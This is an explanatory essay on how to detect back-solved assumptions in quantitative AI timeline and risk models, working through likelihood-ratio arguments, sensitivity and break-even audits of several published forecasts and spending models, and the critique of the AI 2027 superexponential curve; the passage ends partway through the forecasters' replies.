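# Detecting back-solved assumptions in quantitative arguments about AI risk and timelines

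## What it means to back-solve an assumption

Researchers, companies and governments use quantitative models to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. An estimate of the arrival date is usually called an AI timeline. Each model applies a formula to a set of inputs, or parameters, such as a growth rate or a probability, and produces a number. Nobody can directly measure many of the inputs that matter most for AI, so the modeller has to choose their values, usually with some leeway.

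A modeller back-solves an assumption by choosing its value, or some other feature of the model, to get a particular result, and then presenting that result as though it independently supported the conclusion. Choosing an input partly for the output it gives is common and often fine, but the problem starts when the modeller presents that output as a finding. Excel's Goal Seek command automates the choosing step by adjusting a selected cell until a formula returns the answer the user typed in.

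### A toy forecast

Take a model of AI timelines with two inputs. One is how much more effective compute developers need before they can build the system in question. Effective compute is the computation that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms: a method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation counts for as much as a training run ten times larger. The quantities are huge, so modellers count them in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. The other input is how many orders of magnitude developers gain each year. Then:

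arrival year = this year + (orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year)

A simple timeline forecast divides the progress still needed by the progress made each year. If 8 units are needed and 1 is gained each year from 2026, the forecast gives 2034. Someone who wants 2030 can get it by raising the rate to 2 a year or by lowering the requirement to 4. She can also change both, to 6 needed and 1.5 a year, which has the advantage that neither number moves very far. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, has broadly this form, with much more detail in each term.

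Other timeline models do similar arithmetic with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Going from 8-hour tasks to 1,024-hour tasks, about half a working year, takes seven doublings. That is three and a half years if the horizon doubles every six months, and under two years if it doubles every three. Risk models often multiply probabilities instead. If a catastrophe requires four steps, its probability is about 6% when each step is assigned 50%, and about 41% when each is assigned 80%.

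Serious models seldom use single numbers. The modeller gives each input a range, with some values more likely than others. A computer then draws a random value for every input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of dates, usually summarized by the median, which splits the runs into an earlier half and a later half. The method shows uncertainty well but doesn't protect against back-solving, because the modeller still chooses the ranges, and running the simulation more times provides no evidence that a range is right. If the 8 stays fixed and the yearly rate is drawn from a range whose median is 1, the median arrival is 2034. Shifting the range up until its median is 2 moves the median arrival to 2030.

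### Why the output carries no evidence

Evidence for a claim is something more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader updates by multiplying her prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the system arrives by 2030. A modeller then publishes a model that outputs "by 2030". How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how the modeller reached this result. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

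| How the modeller set the inputs | Chance of this output if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From evidence, wherever it led | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| To get 2030 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Reader thinks either equally likely | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |

In the middle row, the model would have produced 2030 in any world, including one where the system arrives in 2060, so the reader should stay at 20%. In the bottom row, an even chance that the model was back-solved removes most of the update it would otherwise justify.

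The best-known statement of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), which imagines two sealed boxes at auction, one with a diamond inside. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make a box more likely to hold the diamond, but none is conclusive. A "clever arguer" sells his services to whichever owner bids more. Box B's owner wins, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a blank sheet, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. The signs he lists may all be genuine, but he had already written his conclusion, so listing them can't make it a better guide to which box holds the diamond. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the sheet is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid." A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance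 of containing the diamond. Her estimate is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led her to a different number.

*The Bottom Line* allows that the choice of conclusion may itself track the truth a little. Perhaps box owners with a stronger case are readier to hire an advocate, or perhaps those who fear their box is empty bid higher. The discussion in *Against the Bottom Line*, a response to the essay, also considers how good the process that picked the conclusion was, and whether people who use it tend to do well. For example, a modeller might build a model to produce 2030 because fifteen years in AI laboratories have convinced her of that date. Her conviction is some evidence for 2030, but the model adds none, so a reader who updates on both counts the same evidence twice.

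A likelihood ratio of 1 also leaves the probability of the conclusion unchanged, so showing that someone back-solved an assumption to get 2030 gives no reason to think the system will come later than 2030.

### Practices that look similar

The same backwards arithmetic turns up in perfectly respectable work, and a reviewer who misses the difference will end up accusing half the field.

Calibration means openly setting an input so that the model reproduces known data. If hardware and algorithms together delivered one order of magnitude of progress a year over the past five years, a modeller may set the rate to 1. She has solved backwards from an observation, and would have used 0.7 if the data had shown that. She cannot then cite the model's fit to those five years as evidence for the model, because she chose the rate to match them.

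Solving backward from a stated target shows what reaching it would require. A government that wants a system by 2030 can ask how fast effective compute would have to grow, and the toy formula gives 2 orders of magnitude a year. Climate modellers do the same when they solve for emissions that keep warming under a set limit. The 2030 date is the government's goal, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast.

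Break-even analysis gives the same 2. The analyst holds the other input at 8, asks what rate the 2030 date requires, and then investigates whether 2 a year is believable. The argument depends on that investigation. A related method is the a fortiori argument, which James Hodges, then at the RAND Corporation, analysed in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), an article on models that nobody has validated or can validate. Hodges describes a colleague's defence of a combat simulation called JANUS. A new weapon always works as advertised in JANUS, which makes the simulation more favourable to the weapon than a real battlefield, so a weapon that does badly there would do worse in a war. The argument can justify rejecting a weapon but never buying one. In the toy model, someone who wants to show that the system will arrive before 2040 might deliberately use the slowest rate that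 anyone defends. If that is 1 a year, the date is 2034, and any faster rate brings it closer. She chose the input with her conclusion in mind, but chose it to make that conclusion harder to reach. Hodges adds that she still has to show that her value really is a bound, which gets harder as a model grows because more unknown inputs have to err against the conclusion.

Finally, a modeller can openly use a model to express an intuition. A forecaster who simply feels that AI is about four years away may write down 8 and 2 to show what that feeling implies. Hodges compares this use to an architect's scale model, which conveys an idea well but can't serve as a building. He worries that people can easily start using such a model for something else. He describes a planned RAND spreadsheet meant to show the US Navy that it was trading spare parts against transport. The spreadsheet would help persuade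 the Navy that the trade-off exists, but would probably be useless for working out how much money a different balance would save.

Back-solving can be deliberate. Hodges reports a programme manager's view that some decisions, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, need a specific number. If people will accept the number only with a model behind it, the manager saw no harm in making a model produce one, provided the analysts were themselves satisfied with the number. Hodges answers that this hides the basis of the number. That seems right, and the same objection applies to a forecaster who has a gut estimate of 10% for catastrophe and builds a chain of six probabilities so that readers will take the 10% seriously.

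### Cherry-picking assumptions

Economists have argued over this problem for longer than AI forecasters have. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, calls one form of it "theoretical cherry picking", which means selecting assumptions, rather than data, that favour a result. This is easier to get away with than selecting data, because a reader can check every step of the derivation and find no error.

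*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer 2020) is mostly about what happens to such models after they are built. Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have only a dubious connection to reality but people apply its conclusions to the real economy. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) quotes his account of how this happens. A theorist called Q builds a model, perhaps only to see what follows from some assumptions. Others begin to write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions". Then people forget the qualification and treat X as a claim about the world. When a doubter questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves respect until someone refutes it with evidence. Pfleiderer rejects both replies, along with appeals to mathematical elegance, tractability, and assumptions being "standard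 in the literature".

The toy model with 2 a year can begin as an honest illustration and, three citations later, be reported as a finding that AI arrives in 2030. Nobody in that chain back-solved an assumption, but the reader at the end of it is in the same position as if someone had.

Not all economists accept Pfleiderer's remedy, which is to put a model's assumptions through a reality filter before taking the model seriously. *Chameleon models in economics* (Hatcher and Minford, 2023) favours rigorous empirical tests wherever possible over rejecting models beforehand because they look unrealistic. This is reasonable in macroeconomics, where new data keep arriving, but it helps less with a forecast of a one-off event. A modeller can test whether effective compute grew by 2 orders of magnitude this year, but can't test the assumed 8 until the system arrives or fails to, which is too late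 for the forecast to be useful. For such inputs, a reader can do little in advance except ask where the number came from.

A long-standing defence of modelling is that it exposes assumptions. An economist interviewed by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, answered the objection that economists can build a model to "show" almost anything by saying that models keep an argument coherent and "lay bare the critical assumptions" behind a conclusion. The toy model supports both the objection and the defence. It can produce any date, but it also makes the assumed 2 a year visible, whereas a pundit who announces "2030" on television gives viewers no assumptions to check.

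### Steering with and without noticing

Some back-solving is conscious. *Toward a Political Economy of Macroeconomic Thinking* (St. Paul, 2011) models a self-interested economist who knows how the economy works and reports a distorted version to influence outcomes. The economist Paul Romer has come close to accusing named colleagues of something similar. According to Uneasy Money's *Romer v. Lucas* (2015), he charged McGrattan and Prescott, and Lucas and Moll, with using mathematics in papers on growth theory to hide assumptions that guaranteed the results their research agendas called for. He later complained more pointedly about Robert Lucas's ideological attachments. Such charges depend on the modellers' motives, which can't be established from the equations alone.

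A route that involves no dishonesty is probably more common. A modeller runs the toy model, gets 2034, and feels that this is late. She checks the rate again, finds that she left out part of the gain from better algorithms, corrects it to 2, gets 2030, and stops. The correction may be sound. But if the first run had given 2030, she would never have looked, and any error that made the date too early would still be there. Each step was honest, but she stopped checking because the result looked right. Psychologists call the general tendency motivated reasoning, meaning that people search harder for reasons against what they do not want to believe.

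Hodges saw this happening in combat modelling, where validation usually meant checking whether the output looked reasonable and changing the model if it did not. To illustrate the problem, he proposes a cheaper method in which he would draw up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, hire his fifteen-year-old nephew to fill them in, and throw away any set for which nobody can invent a plausible explanation. He thinks this is quite close to what modellers did.

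A model's output usually still carries some evidence when motivated reasoning shaped its assumptions, but none when they were invented outright. The modeller who felt that 2034 was late could only move the rate to a value she could justify to herself. If every source she found had put the rate below 1.2, her forecast would have had to stay at 2032 or later. So the likelihood ratio is above 1 but below that of an honest model, and it falls towards 1 as the range of defensible values widens. That range is very wide for many AI inputs.

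In *Selection Bias in Economic Theory*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson concedes that theorists can so easily choose assumptions to get the answers they want that outsiders gain little from their extra sophistication. He suggests taking policy advice only from a few simple, standard models that can support either side of a dispute, depending on the measurements. A commenter objected that once everyone knows the model, it is easier to see which statistics to feed it. Standard models thus make it harder to back-solve through the choice of model, but they shift the temptation to the inputs.

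### Who is tempted, and in which direction

Hanson says authors, funders and referees have answers they "expect and want to see". Equitable Growth's *Must Read* on the Romer dispute describes the resulting incentives as a game in which an economist in the Chicago tradition wins by finding a reason why an apparent market failure is really efficient, and one in the Berkeley tradition wins by finding the opposite.

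Back-solving may also occur in arguments about AI, though the examples here are inferred from incentives, not from findings about anyone's conduct. A foundation that has committed its money to preparing for AI soon has reason to like early dates, and its applicants know that. Early dates and high probabilities of catastrophe help campaigners for a pause, while low probabilities help campaigners against regulation. Companies have incentives in both directions, because an early date helps them raise money and recruit staff, while a low risk estimate helps them with regulators. Sceptics who have said for years that advanced AI is far off have reputations to protect, and for them the convenient value in the toy model is 0.5 a year, which gives 2042.

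Everyone in the argument has some motive, so pointing out motives settles very little. Yudkowsky anticipates this and closes his essay by warning readers to apply it to their own thinking. Calling an opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument, and even the world's cleverest arguer may be right that the Sun is shining.

Back-solving is hardest to notice when a forecaster does it to sound reasonable to colleagues rather than to support a side. Suppose the inputs she believes give 2030, but most published medians are around 2040. She lowers her rate from 2 to 1, calls this conservative, and publishes 2034. If the published medians had been earlier than hers, she would have raised the rate for the same reason. Few reviewers will object, because the change made the result less surprising, and the next forecaster will treat 2034 as another independent estimate to stay close to.

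## Finding the inputs that decide the result

Motives are weak evidence, so an audit starts with the arithmetic. In most models, the conclusion depends heavily on only a few of the inputs. Anyone who wants to steer the result has to change one of those few or change several others slightly, so a reviewer should identify the important inputs before checking where any number came from.

### The procedure

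The reviewer lists every input, including those that the modeller fixed without comment. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. This timelines model comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. One parameter sets the maximum level of coding automation. Its default is 105%, which Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary. This parameter belongs on the list along with the more widely debated growth rates.

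She then varies each input over its defensible range, holds the others fixed, and records how much the answer changes. The defensible range covers every value for which an informed person has given a reason, including critics' values. The modeller's own range is a poor substitute because modellers can choose its width to suit their purposes. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes modellers who understate the uncertainty of their inputs to make the output look precise, and others who overstate it to defeat a regulator's assessment.

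An input is decisive if its range is wide enough to change the conclusion. Kwa identifies one such input in the AI Futures Model, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. By his account, that input alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. AC is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

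Testing inputs one at a time isn't enough, because inputs interact. The toy forecast of 8 orders of magnitude at 1 a year gives 2034. Halving the rate adds eight years, and raising the requirement to 12 adds four. A reviewer who adds these effects expects 2046, but making both changes gives 2050, 24 years from the start, because the slower rate also applies to the extra requirement. Adding single effects works only in additive models, where the effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the others, and few interesting models are additive. Lo Piano and colleagues complain that the great majority of sensitivity analyses in nutrition and public health economics still vary one factor at a time.

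Kwa built a simpler model with eight inputs, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The two inputs that matter most are how much more efficient AI has to become for automation to spread and how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. Changing only the second to a high value gives 2034. Changing only the first gives 2036 only near the top of its range. Kwa concludes that getting past 2036 takes high values of both, a combination that a reader who saw only the single-input results might not think to test.

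Last, the reviewer solves the model backwards. She picks a conclusion, such as "not before 2035", and works out the break-even value of each input in turn. A back-solver does the same arithmetic in private, but the reviewer compares these values with the evidence.

### A timelines model with three inputs

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a forecast small enough to audit by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so the authors track the uplift minus 1 and assume that this quantity doubles at a steady pace until it reaches the level that corresponds to AC:

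months to AC = D × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

D is the doubling time in months, and the logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now and 20x at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

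Estimates of present uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x and METR thinks that result is biased downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. The staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction, and Kokotajlo went up to 5 in deference to colleagues who think it is longer. The last column below uses a doubling time of 10 months to allow for a determined sceptic. Uplift at AC stays at 20x.

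| Uplift now | Months to AC if D = 3.5 | If D = 5 | If D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |

The effect of this input also depends on D. Moving from 2x to 1.2x adds 12 months when D is 5 and 23 months when D is 10. The third input has a much smaller effect. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift at AC of 32x, while Kokotajlo uses 20x, and switching to 32x adds less than four months.

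Solving backwards shows the difference between the inputs much more clearly. Each cell in the next table gives the value one input must take to produce the date at the top of its column, with the other two held at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Input | His median | For December 2027 | For December 2029 | For December 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.8 months | 9.4 months | 23.5 months |
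| Uplift now | 2x | 3.1x | 1.07x | 1.00002x |
| Uplift at AC | 20x | 10x | 257x | about 1,000,000x |

A forecaster could reach December 2027 by choosing a doubling time of 3.8 months or a present uplift of 3.1x. The cited evidence would allow either, so that conclusion is easy to back-solve, and a reviewer should examine both choices closely. December 2029 needs a present uplift close to the lowest measurement, or a doubling time almost twice Kokotajlo's. Neither uplift input can plausibly produce December 2034, which is 100 months away, because one would have to be indistinguishable from no speed-up and the other would have to be absurd. The doubling time would have to be 23.5 months, but the surveys show more than three doublings in under a year. Even with a present uplift of 1.04x, it would have to be about 11 months.

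Put through this formula, the evidence that Lifland and colleagues cite supports dates from about May 2027 to the spring of 2030. Someone who expects AC in the late 2030s has to argue that the trend will slow sharply or that the formula is wrong, because disputing today's uplift can't move the date that far. Lifland himself gives such possibilities considerable weight. His overall forecast has a median of January 2030 but gives a one-in-ten chance that AC arrives after October 2070, which the three-input formula could reproduce only with a doubling time of about ten years. He adjusts for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, neither of which is among the three inputs.

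One commenter under the post doubted that the third input has a correct value. The commenter argued that a tool that multiplies the work of human coders produces nothing when there are no human coders, however large the speed-up. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project page, AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. Sensitivity analysis can't decide between these views. The forecast hardly changes whether the threshold is 20x or 32x, but that is reassuring only if such a threshold exists.

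### Ranges that move and inputs that stay fixed

Defensible ranges can go out of date quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3x to 3x. The forecasters converted METR's estimate into an AI speed-up of 1.7x. Their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone than AC, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

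The 1.7x can't go straight into the table, because it measures the pace of all AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa (2026) quotes a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the speed-up in researchers' work raised to the power of 0.55. On that rule, 1.7x overall requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive, and the speed-up in coding alone is presumably higher. This makes the bottom two rows of the first table hard to defend in Anthropic's case. Outsiders can check only part of the basis for the 1.7x figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

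A sensitivity analysis can also mislead because it covers only the inputs its author varied, as in Kwa's own estimate of researcher uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and in the simplest version of his model the uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.8x. He then varied how well extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work, which an economist would expect to matter, but the answer stayed between about 2.6x and 3.1x. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their hours away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times the output, and the two effects nearly cancel.

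Kwa's assumption that coding took half of researchers' time is roughly the median of what people told him when he asked. He keeps the share fixed and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. In his simplest formula, uplift falls to 2x if the share was a third. If AI also writes longer code for the same function, by a factor of 1.83 that Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, then output really rose 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to 2x at a share of 47%, barely below the assumed half. His conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x is robust to the input he tested most thoroughly, but correcting for code length and slightly lowering the coding share would together overturn it.

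Code output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the old level over three quarters. Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain much of the later rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start. He also counted no speed-up outside coding, which biases his figure downwards. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

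The same steps work on arguments about risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. How much of that amount society should actually spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

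In Jones's model, the first dollar is worth spending only if

−T × ln(1 − ξ) × φ × risk × value of life > 1

T is the number of years before the danger either happens or passes, with a baseline of 10. Risk is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything to prevent it, set at 1%. φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate. Both are 50% in the baseline. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of average consumption, and is about 122 after discounting. With these inputs, the left side equals 4.2, well above the threshold, and Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

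Jones changes one input at a time and reports that spending stays above 5% of GDP in every case. The table lists the unfavourable cases. Its last column, calculated by solving the condition above, gives the value at which spending would fall to zero if only that input changed.

| Input | Baseline | Jones's unfavourable case | Best spending in that case | Value at which spending falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
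| Extinction risk | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.24% |
| Share of risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Effect of one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 15% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $2.4 million |

Combining any two of the first three unfavourable cases brings the left side of the condition below 1, so the best level of spending is zero, even though the result looks very solid when each row is read alone. For instance, a risk of 0.5% with φ at 20% gives 0.85. Jones also reports 10 million simulations in which the inputs varied together. A third of them gave zero spending, which he attributes to low risk combined with spending that doesn't work well. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs justified at least 1%.

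The decisive inputs, then, are the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. Jones chose a value for the risk that works against his own conclusion. He uses 1%, although he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This is the a fortiori argument that Hodges described, and it holds up well. At a risk of 10%, spending would still be worthwhile if a whole year's GDP removed only 2% of the removable danger, so the size of the risk hardly matters for people who hold that view. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, its size is decisive, because the model then recommends spending nothing.

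Jones, however, gives no measurement for either of the 50% effectiveness figures, and neither is a lower bound. In the simulations he spreads each evenly over nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. That spread is still a choice, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It gives only a 12% chance that φ lies below its break-even value. Someone who thinks money can do little about the danger would put most of the probability below that value and get a very different average from the same model.

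Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states its main result as a break-even value. If transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and carries a single risk of extinction when it arrives, a planner should allow it only if that risk is below 0.28%. This form is helpful because readers can compare the threshold with their own estimate. The threshold depends on a 3% discount rate and a particular degree of risk aversion, so it needs a sensitivity analysis too. Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner who puts the risk at about 1% should pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. This assumes the payment is certain to remove the risk, which sets the input that decides Jones's result, how well the money works, at its most favourable value.

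### The discount rate in climate economics

Climate economists had this argument nearly two decades earlier, about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an economist marks down later costs. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world GDP every year, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the comparison depends on the discount rate. Stern used about 1.4%, while William Nordhaus, known for his DICE model of climate economics, used about 5.5%. $100 of damage in 100 years is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and about 50 cents at Nordhaus's.

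Stern and Nordhaus both calculated their discount rate as a pure preference for the present, plus a factor for how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people multiplied by the growth rate of consumption. Stern's figures were 0.1% + 1 × 1.3%, and Nordhaus's were 1.5% + 2 × 2%. In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into the DICE model, and the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. When he kept the preference for the present close to zero but raised the factor on growth to 3, the recommended price fell almost all the way back. Stern's conclusion depended on low values for both the preference for the present and the factor on growth.

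Stern did publish a sensitivity analysis, which Andrea Saltelli and Beatrice D'Hombres criticised in their 2010 paper *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. In a later chapter, Lo Piano, Saltelli and colleagues point out that Stern turned to sensitivity analysis only after critics had contested his assessment, and judge that it looked weak by the standards of an audit. One of their rules for modellers is to find the sensitive assumptions "before they find you". An analysis published in the middle of a dispute looks like a defence, and readers have reason to wonder which ranges its author left out.

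A better analysis would not have ended the dispute either. Both sides already knew that the discount rate decides the answer, and the analysis could not have shown which rate to use. Stern defended his rate on ethical grounds. He argued that giving people's welfare less weight because they were born later is a form of discrimination, and that the only good reason to discount it at all is the small chance that humanity won't exist by then. His 0.1% a year represents that chance. Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the returns people actually get on investments, since money spent on cutting emissions could otherwise be invested to make future generations richer. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as future growth, and largely about values.

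In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that models of this type are close to useless for policy. Modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, he wrote, and these inputs have huge effects on the output, including the social cost of carbon that governments use in regulation. He later added that a modeller has enough freedom to get almost any result. John Weyant, who has run comparisons of such models at Stanford for decades, answered that their main use is to work out what follows from given assumptions, and that they do this well. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued that regulators need some figure for climate damage and that an imperfect model can at least be improved.

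Pindyck is right that modelers have freedom in choosing inputs, but how much they have depends on the model and the evidence. In the three-input formula, no value that anyone has measured produces AC in 2034. A model "can yield almost any result" only when the defensible ranges of its decisive inputs are wide, and a break-even table shows how wide they would have to be. Weyant's answer works as long as people report the result together with its assumptions. Pfleiderer's chameleons are models whose results are reported without them.

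### Decisive inputs and back-solved ones

An input can decide the result without having been back-solved. The arithmetic of the climate dispute doesn't show that Stern picked 1.4% because it justified strong action. Any rate he put into the formula would have favoured one side or another, and his reason for this one was much older than the Review. Frank Ramsey had argued in 1928 that discounting later people's enjoyments was ethically indefensible.

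Kokotajlo had the earliest median of the three authors, but his value for the most powerful input in the AI Futures Project's formula, the doubling time, made his forecast later, contrary to what a critic might suspect. The survey trend supported a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would have put AC in late 2027. He used 5 months, which delayed AC by six months. The forecasters write in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his uplift inputs. A sensitivity analysis would not have revealed any of this, because its results don't depend on who chose the numbers or why.

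The test can also miss back-solving, since a modeller can change several inputs slightly instead of changing one a lot. Someone who wants an earlier date from the three-input formula could choose a doubling time of 4 months, a present uplift of 2.5x and an uplift at AC of 15x. Changed singly, these move the date by about four, three and two months, too little for anyone to object. Together they bring AC forward from May 2028 to September 2027. To catch this, a reviewer has to move all the inputs a modest distance at once in the direction that favours the conclusion, then do the same in the opposite direction. If the published values sit on the favourable side of nearly every range, the reviewer has a reason to ask how the modeller chose each of them, including those that looked too minor to check.

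## Checking whether the model's structure fixes the answer

Varying a model's inputs doesn't test its equations, which the modeller also chooses. In a timelines model, she picks a functional form, the type of curve or equation the model assumes. In a risk model, she usually lists the steps that lead to disaster. Either choice can determine the conclusion even when every number in the model looks reasonable.

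In the toy forecast, the system needs 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and a constant gain of 1 a year gives an arrival date of 2034. If the gain starts at 1 and grows by 25% a year, the total passes 8 within five years, and the date moves to 2031. If the gain starts at 1 and shrinks by 15% a year, the total levels off below 7, and the system never arrives. A forecaster using any of the three models would report the same two inputs, a requirement of 8 and a current rate of 1.

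### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a leading company develops a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. An SC can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model that supported this date. Its simpler method extends METR's measurements of time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. SC arrives soon after the horizon reaches a threshold, which Eli Lifland put at 10 years of working time and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half.

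The forecasters didn't commit themselves to one functional form. In 45–50% of the simulated runs the horizon grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. In 10% of runs each doubling takes longer than the last. In the remaining 40–45% growth is "superexponential", and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.65, and so on. Adding these up gives

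months for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in the result. For any later date the formula returns complex numbers, which have no meaning as lengths of time.

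The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's threshold of 10 working years from three starting points. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

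Making the AI's horizon 60 billion times shorter delays SC by eight months on the superexponential curve and by more than thirteen years on the exponential one. Raising the threshold from 10 years to 1,200, the top of Lifland's range, adds four months on the superexponential curve and 31 months on the exponential one. A reviewer who varied these two inputs only within the superexponential runs would conclude that the forecast is robust to both, but that robustness comes from the shape of the curve.

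The percentage matters much more. The 16.3 doublings take 51 months at 5% and 22 months at 20%. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every superexponential run and gave no reason for it. Lifland added a range in May 2025, which moved the median by only one month. A range centred near the old value would be expected to have little effect, so the small shift doesn't help to show that the centre was right.

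A Reddit user called mambo-12345 ran a version of the nanosecond test on the model itself. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the runs used the other curves. So changing the model's main measurement shifted its median but had little effect on the runs that produced the 2026 peak.

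### The forecasters' replies

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to the test. They think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so each doubling time depends on the horizon, not the calendar date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the starting doubling time. By this rule, the doubling just before 15 minutes took 5 months and the one before that took 5.6. Going back 36 doublings to 15 nanoseconds gives a starting doubling time of about 16 years, which puts an infinite horizon about 163 years away.

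This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, and it makes the starting horizon matter again. But the published code did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed only the horizon got a date that the forecasters would have rejected. The rule also makes no difference at the real starting point, where a 15-minute horizon, a 4.5-month doubling time and the choice of 10% still make the horizon infinite after 45 months.

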